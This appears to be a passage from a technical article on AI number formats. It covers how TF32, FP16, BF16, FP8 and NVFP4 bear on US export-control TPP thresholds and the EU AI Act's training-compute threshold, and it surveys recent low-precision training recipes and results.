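MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, and TPP equals peak TFLOP/s times bit length. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. TPP uses only dense speeds, so NVIDIA's sparsity figures don't affect it. The agency assumes that the peak is "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its documents, so the dense figures in a brochure have legal weight.

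A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China and a number of other countries. The A100 exceeds this in every short format:

- TF32: 156 × 32 = 4,992
- FP16 and BF16: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- 8-bit integers: 624 × 8 = 4,992
- 4-bit integers: 1,248 × 4 = 4,992

The results are equal because the A100's speed doubles each time the format's length halves, so weighting by length cancels the advantage of quoting a shorter format. The A100 scores only 624 in ordinary FP32, and the V100 scores 2,000 in FP16.

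Counting TF32 as a 32-bit format is one reading of the rule. The control entry does not mention TF32, and it defines bit length as the largest length among "the inputs to the multiply operation". A TF32 instruction takes its inputs from 32-bit registers, but the multiplier uses only 19 bits of each. Counted as 19 bits, TF32 would score 2,964, well below the threshold. The choice does not affect the A100's result, because FP16 gives 4,992 anyway. It would matter for a chip that ran TF32 as fast as FP16. At the A100's FP16 speed, such a chip would score 9,984 if TF32 counts as 32 bits and 5,928 if it counts as 19.

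Slowing the A100 by 4% would bring its TPP below 4,800, but the rule has a second test for slower chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the stricter category if its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of 6.04. At a TPP just under 4,800, its density would be 5.81, low enough to avoid the stricter category, but the chip would still fall under a lower controlled category.

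US export controls still use TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must meet further conditions, including having an independent US laboratory confirm the chips' specifications before export. Previously, the agency presumed that it would refuse such exports. One of the rule's examples is NVIDIA's H200, which has the same peak speeds as the H100 and so a TPP of about 15,800.

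By the same formula, the B200 scores 36,000 in every tensor-core format in the table. The B300 scores 36,000 in FP8, FP16 and TF32 but 54,000 in FP4. The added memory-bandwidth limit accounts for how fast a chip supplies its tensor cores with data, which TPP does not measure and which can differ greatly between chips with equal TPP.

### The EU's training threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts the operations used to train a model rather than measuring the speed of a chip. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act's definition covers any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers, whatever their length, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one.

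Switching a given training run from FP32 to TF32 doesn't change the number of operations, which depends mainly on the size of the network and the amount of training data. This limits the loophole, but a faster format does let a developer reach the threshold sooner. At peak speed, 10,000 A100s would take 594 days in FP32, 74 days in TF32 and 37 days in BF16. The same number of B200s would take about five days in BF16 and a little over one day in FP4. Real runs take longer because they fall short of peak speed.

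Number formats do matter when a developer estimates the number of training operations from hardware use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines permit this method, which multiplies the number of GPUs by the training time, the peak speed and the fraction of the peak achieved. For example, 10,000 A100s training for 100 days at 40% of their TF32 peak perform about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. If the developer mistakenly used the FP16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s, or the TF32 peak with sparsity, which is the same number, the estimate would rise to 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. Emulation creates a similar ambiguity, because TF32x3 performs three multiplications on the hardware for each one in the network.

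## From TF32 to 16-, 8- and 4-bit training

TF32 was a stopgap for large models. On an A100, the 16-bit formats have twice TF32's peak speed and halve the memory traffic. They also halve the memory needed to keep each layer's outputs until the backward pass. Unlike TF32, they require changes to the program, and shorter formats require more changes.

### 16 bits: loss scaling and master weights

FP16's main problem in training is its narrow range. Many gradients are tiny, and the smallest positive number FP16 can represent is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. Anything below half of that rounds to zero. If a weight's gradient is 0.00000002, for example, FP16 rounds it to 0 and the weight doesn't change.

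Mixed-precision training avoids this with loss scaling. Before the backward pass, the program multiplies the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, by a factor such as 1,024. This makes every gradient 1,024 times larger. The gradient above becomes 0.00002, which FP16 can hold. The program then converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by 1,024 before it updates the weights. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow, and the software usually skips that update and lowers the factor.

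FP16 training also needs an FP32 copy of the weights, known as the master weights. The optimizer updates this copy because FP16's 10 mantissa bits would round small updates away. The program then rounds the weights to FP16 for each multiplication.

BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32, so it can be used without loss scaling. But it is less precise. Its values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, which makes master weights even more necessary. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), BF16's resistance to overflow and underflow made language models much easier to train, and the format quickly became the standard.

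### 8 bits: scale factors

Eight bits are too few to give both a wide range and good precision. E4M3, the 8-bit format in most of the work described here, has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its positive values run from about 0.002 to 448. Software therefore divides numbers by a scale factor to fit them into this range and multiplies the result by that factor afterward.

The simplest scheme uses one scaling factor for a whole matrix, but then a single outlier can determine the factor for every entry. If the largest entry is scaled to 448, entries scaled below about 0.001 round to zero. Block scaling limits this loss by giving each small group of numbers its own factor.

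The best-known early demonstration of FP8 training was DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with most matrix products in FP8. It used one scale factor for each 128 × 128 block of weights and one for every 128 consecutive values in the other matrices. To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16 on about a trillion tokens, and the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss.

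DeepSeek also found that the tensor cores of its H800 GPUs kept only about 14 bits when they added up FP8 products. It moved the partial sums to the ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products, much as Ootomo and Yokota had done to recover FP32 accuracy from TF32. In September 2025, NVIDIA described FP8 training as "now widely adopted" in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs apply the scale factors in hardware. Their tensor cores read a factor with each block, multiply the block's partial dot product by it, and add up the results in higher precision. In MXFP8, 32 values share one 8-bit factor. In NVFP4, 16 values do. The factors add slightly to the storage:

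- MXFP8: (32 × 8 + 8) / 32 = 8.25 bits per value
- NVFP4: (16 × 4 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 bits per value

### 4 bits: smaller blocks

A 4-bit number in NVFP4 has a sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. Its magnitude can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the scale factor fits the block of numbers that share it.

Blackwell also supports MXFP4, which uses the same 4-bit numbers as NVFP4 but in blocks of 32. Its scale factors have to be powers of two, while NVFP4 stores its factors in E4M3, which allows values in between. If the largest number in a block is 9, NVFP4 can divide the block by 1.5, so that 9 becomes 6 and comes back as exactly 9. MXFP4 has to divide by 2, because dividing by 1 would leave 9 out of range. The 9 becomes 4.5, rounds to 4 and comes back as 8. A small entry of 0.45 in the same block comes back as 0.75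 in NVFP4 and as 0 in MXFP4.

E4M3 scale factors have a limited range, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale factor for the whole matrix. Computing it takes an extra pass through memory, because the GPU must find the largest entry before it can convert any entries.

| Format | Values per block | Block's scale factor | Bits per value | Peak speed relative to BF16 (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | – | none | 16 | 1 |
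| MXFP8 | 32 | power of two | 8.25 | 2 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 | 6 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | E4M3 | 4.5 | 6 |

NVIDIA compared the two 4-bit formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format and in BF16. The loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, which would offset much of the gain from faster arithmetic.

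### Stochastic rounding

Suppose a gradient is 3.2 after scaling. The nearest 4-bit values are 3 and 4, and rounding to nearest always gives 3. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, so the average is right:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2

Stochastic rounding makes a single result less accurate. For 3.2, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for rounding to nearest. But the gradient of a weight combines contributions from every token in a batch. If 1,000 contributions are all 3.2, rounding each to nearest gives an average of 3, and the error stays at 0.2 however many more are added. With stochastic rounding, the average is typically off by only 0.4 / √1,000, or about 0.013. Real batches are far larger, with about 6 million tokens per update in NVIDIA's main test of NVFP4.

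Real gradients vary, so some of the errors from rounding to nearest cancel. Small gradients are a bigger problem. Any value below 0.25 after scaling rounds to 0 every time, so a weight that gets many small gradients in the same direction may not change at all. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, so the average stays 0.1. Bias in one layer's gradients also enters the gradients of the layers below and recurs at the next training step. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) gives this compounding as the reason backward passes tolerate random error better than bias.

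In the forward pass, rounding errors aren't averaged over the batch, because each token's values go straight into the next layer. The size of each error matters more there. NVIDIA therefore rounds weights and layer inputs to nearest, which gives smaller individual errors, and uses stochastic rounding only for gradients.

### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter test

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a training run on 10 trillion tokens. The model combined transformer layers with Mamba layers, a cheaper alternative to attention. NVIDIA trained it once in NVFP4 and once in FP8, with block scaling modeled on DeepSeek's. Besides stochastic rounding, the 4-bit recipe had three main ingredients:

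- **Some layers in BF16.** NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. Training diverged when every linear layer ran in FP4.
- **Square blocks for weights.** The backward pass uses the transpose of the weight matrix. With blocks of 1 × 16, the rows and columns would get different scale factors, and the same weight could have one value in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. A 16 × 16 block gives the same value in both.
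- **Random Hadamard transforms.** These spread outliers across a block. A block with one entry of 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen entries of 4 or −4, which fit a 4-bit format much better. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a matrix product leaves the exact answer unchanged. NVIDIA used it only for the product that computes the weights' gradients.

The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Benchmark scores were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did better on multilingual tests (80.2 against 77.9) and worse on code (56.7 against 59.5). NVIDIA suspects that the lower code score is noise. This is plausible with one run per format, but noise could equally explain the higher multilingual score.

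The loss gap is more informative than the benchmark scores, and it matters more than one would guess from them. In the comparison with MXFP4, making up one percentage point of loss took about a third more training data. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last phase of training closes much of the gap.

When NVIDIA removed any one of the ingredients partway through the run, the loss got worse. Smaller models appear to tolerate such removals better. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which used models of 340 million to 7 billion parameters, measured a gap to BF16 of 0.94% for NVIDIA's recipe and 0.59% after adding the HCP technique. Removing stochastic rounding from the improved recipe raised the gap only to 0.66%. It is unclear how far such comparisons apply to larger runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its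 tests of medium-sized models.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA then used nearly the same recipe on a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, or experts. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token, and NVIDIA pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

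NVIDIA reports that the loss was less than 0.4% above BF16's on average. Rather than train the whole model again in BF16 for comparison, NVIDIA took copies of it after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched all their matrices to BF16, and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. At first the copies' loss was 0.25% to 0.28% lower than the main run's. By the end, the gap had grown to 0.33% and 0.34% for the two earlier copies and shrunk to 0.03% for the last.

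This shows how much a short stretch of BF16 can recover. It may understate the total harm from 4-bit training, because each copy started from weights that NVFP4 had produced, and 74 billion tokens is less than 0.4% of the full run. The 0.03% also looks better than it is, because the main run became unstable around 16 trillion tokens and its loss began to rise. The BF16 copy did the same, which is why the two curves met.

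NVIDIA never found the cause of that instability. Switching to BF16 did not stop it, so the 4-bit arithmetic in use at the time was probably not the cause, although earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. Lowering the learning rate early kept the run stable, and NVIDIA shortened the planned training to 20 trillion tokens.

An earlier failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, did come from low precision, but in a 16-bit step. To speed up communication between GPUs, NVIDIA had begun summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Part of that gradient came from two auxiliary predictors, each with a weight of only 0.05, and with BF16's 7 mantissa bits, such small additions to a larger sum were lost to rounding. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32 for the sums, and training recovered.

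### Why a threefold peak gave an 8% gain

NVIDIA's 2025 paper was about accuracy and did not report how much time NVFP4 saved. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported the time saved for Inkling 2 Small. Compared with using MXFP8 throughout, its 4-bit recipe made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster in its largest jobs. On the GB300 systems it used, NVFP4 has three times the peak speed of MXFP8.

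Most of the difference comes from how little of the work moved to 4 bits. Thinking Machines used NVFP4 only in the forward pass and only in the expert layers. The backward pass, with two of the three matrix products per layer, ran in MXFP8 with stochastic rounding. Even if a training run consisted entirely of matrix products, and every forward product ran three times faster, the run would speed up by only 29%:

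1 / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 1.29

Real runs also spend time on attention, normalization, conversion between formats and communication between GPUs. Thinking Machines found that communication became a bottleneck once the arithmetic was faster, and it compressed the data the GPUs exchange. If the products that moved to NVFP4 ran three times faster, the 8% implies that they would have taken about 11% of the time in the MXFP8 version. If they sped up by less, their share was larger.

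Reinforcement learning gains more because it spends time generating answers. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and a training step then makes the better ones more likely. Generation uses only forward passes and requires reading the model's weights from memory for each new token. NVFP4 weights take 45% less space than MXFP8 weights.

### Two claims to the largest 4-bit run

NVIDIA called Nemotron 3 Ultra the largest-scale demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training to date. Five months later, Thinking Machines called Inkling 2 Small the largest model it knew of that was trained "end-to-end" with a 4-bit forward pass, which does not contradict NVIDIA's claim.

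Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the model's size as 594 billion parameters, compared with Nemotron's 550 billion. "End-to-end" means that the lab used the same number formats from the start of pretraining through the last round of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's claim concerns pretraining. NVIDIA converted the finished Nemotron to 4-bit after training, a step Thinking Machines did not need.

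By other measures, NVIDIA's use of 4-bit arithmetic went further. Nemotron has 55 billion active parameters to Inkling's 17 billion, so each token takes roughly three times as much computation in Nemotron. In the layers it converted, NVIDIA also used NVFP4 for all three matrix products, including the two in the backward pass, where bias does the most harm.

### Precision in reinforcement learning

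Reinforcement learning has revived interest in FP16. Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train the model on them. Both programs calculate how likely the model was to produce each token, and the training algorithm assumes that these probabilities match. But the programs add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the probabilities differ.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* traces the problem to BF16's short mantissa and proposes returning to FP16, whose values are eight times as finely spaced. FP16's narrow range is less of a risk at this stage because pretraining has already settled the scale of the model's weights and layer outputs.

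*Relax* (2026) tests this idea on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The average difference between the two programs' log-probabilities fell from 0.0122 in BF16 to 0.0016 in FP16, a factor of nearly eight, roughly as expected from FP16's finer spacing. The FP16 run also learned faster at first, reaching positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but by the end the two runs' rewards were nearly the same.

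Reinforcement learning can also work in 4 bits. In LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model earned closely overlapping rewards in BF16 and in five configurations that used MXFP8 or NVFP4, and the shorter formats reduced the time spent generating answers. This is compatible with the argument for FP16, which is about agreement between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model. Both can use coarse numbers as long as they round them in much the same way. LMSYS compared the short formats with BF16, which has a mismatch of its own, so FP16 might still have learned faster.

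### What stays in 16 or 32 bits

In 4-bit training, the inputs to most of the network's matrix products are in 4-bit precision, while the outputs are in BF16 or FP32. In its 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors), output layer, normalization and attention in BF16 or FP32. It kept the master weights, their gradients and the optimizer states in FP32.

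These FP32 numbers take up most of the memory for the weights. The optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight. Together with the master weight and the gradient, that makes four FP32 numbers, or 16 bytes, per parameter. For 12 billion parameters that is 192 gigabytes, while the NVFP4 copy of the weights would take less than 7.

Attention stays in higher precision partly for accuracy. It turns scores into weights with softmax, which is exponential and can magnify small errors in the scores. NVIDIA therefore applies NVFP4 first to the layers between the attention steps, which account for most of the arithmetic. Using 4-bit precision for attention may also add little speed. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, Hu (2026) found that 4-bit tensor cores do not automatically speed up attention on Blackwell, because softmax and the conversions around it take most of the time once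 the matrix products are faster.

### TF32 in current hardware

Such a training run makes little use of TF32, because most of the steps that remain in FP32 do not multiply matrices. TF32 remains useful for programs that still multiply FP32 matrices, including convolutional networks in PyTorch (where TF32 is on by default as of version 2.14), smaller models that nobody has converted, and scientific software that uses TF32x3 to get close to FP32 accuracy.

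NVIDIA kept TF32 in its Blackwell GPUs, including the B300, where it runs 15 times as fast as FP32 on the ordinary units. AMD, by contrast, lists TF32 among the matrix formats of its MI300 series, but marks it as software emulation for the MI350 series and leaves it out for the MI400 series. In an interview for Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Freshly-baked MI350*, the chip's chief architect explained that AMD expected BF16 to replace TF32 in most models and could make BF16 much faster.
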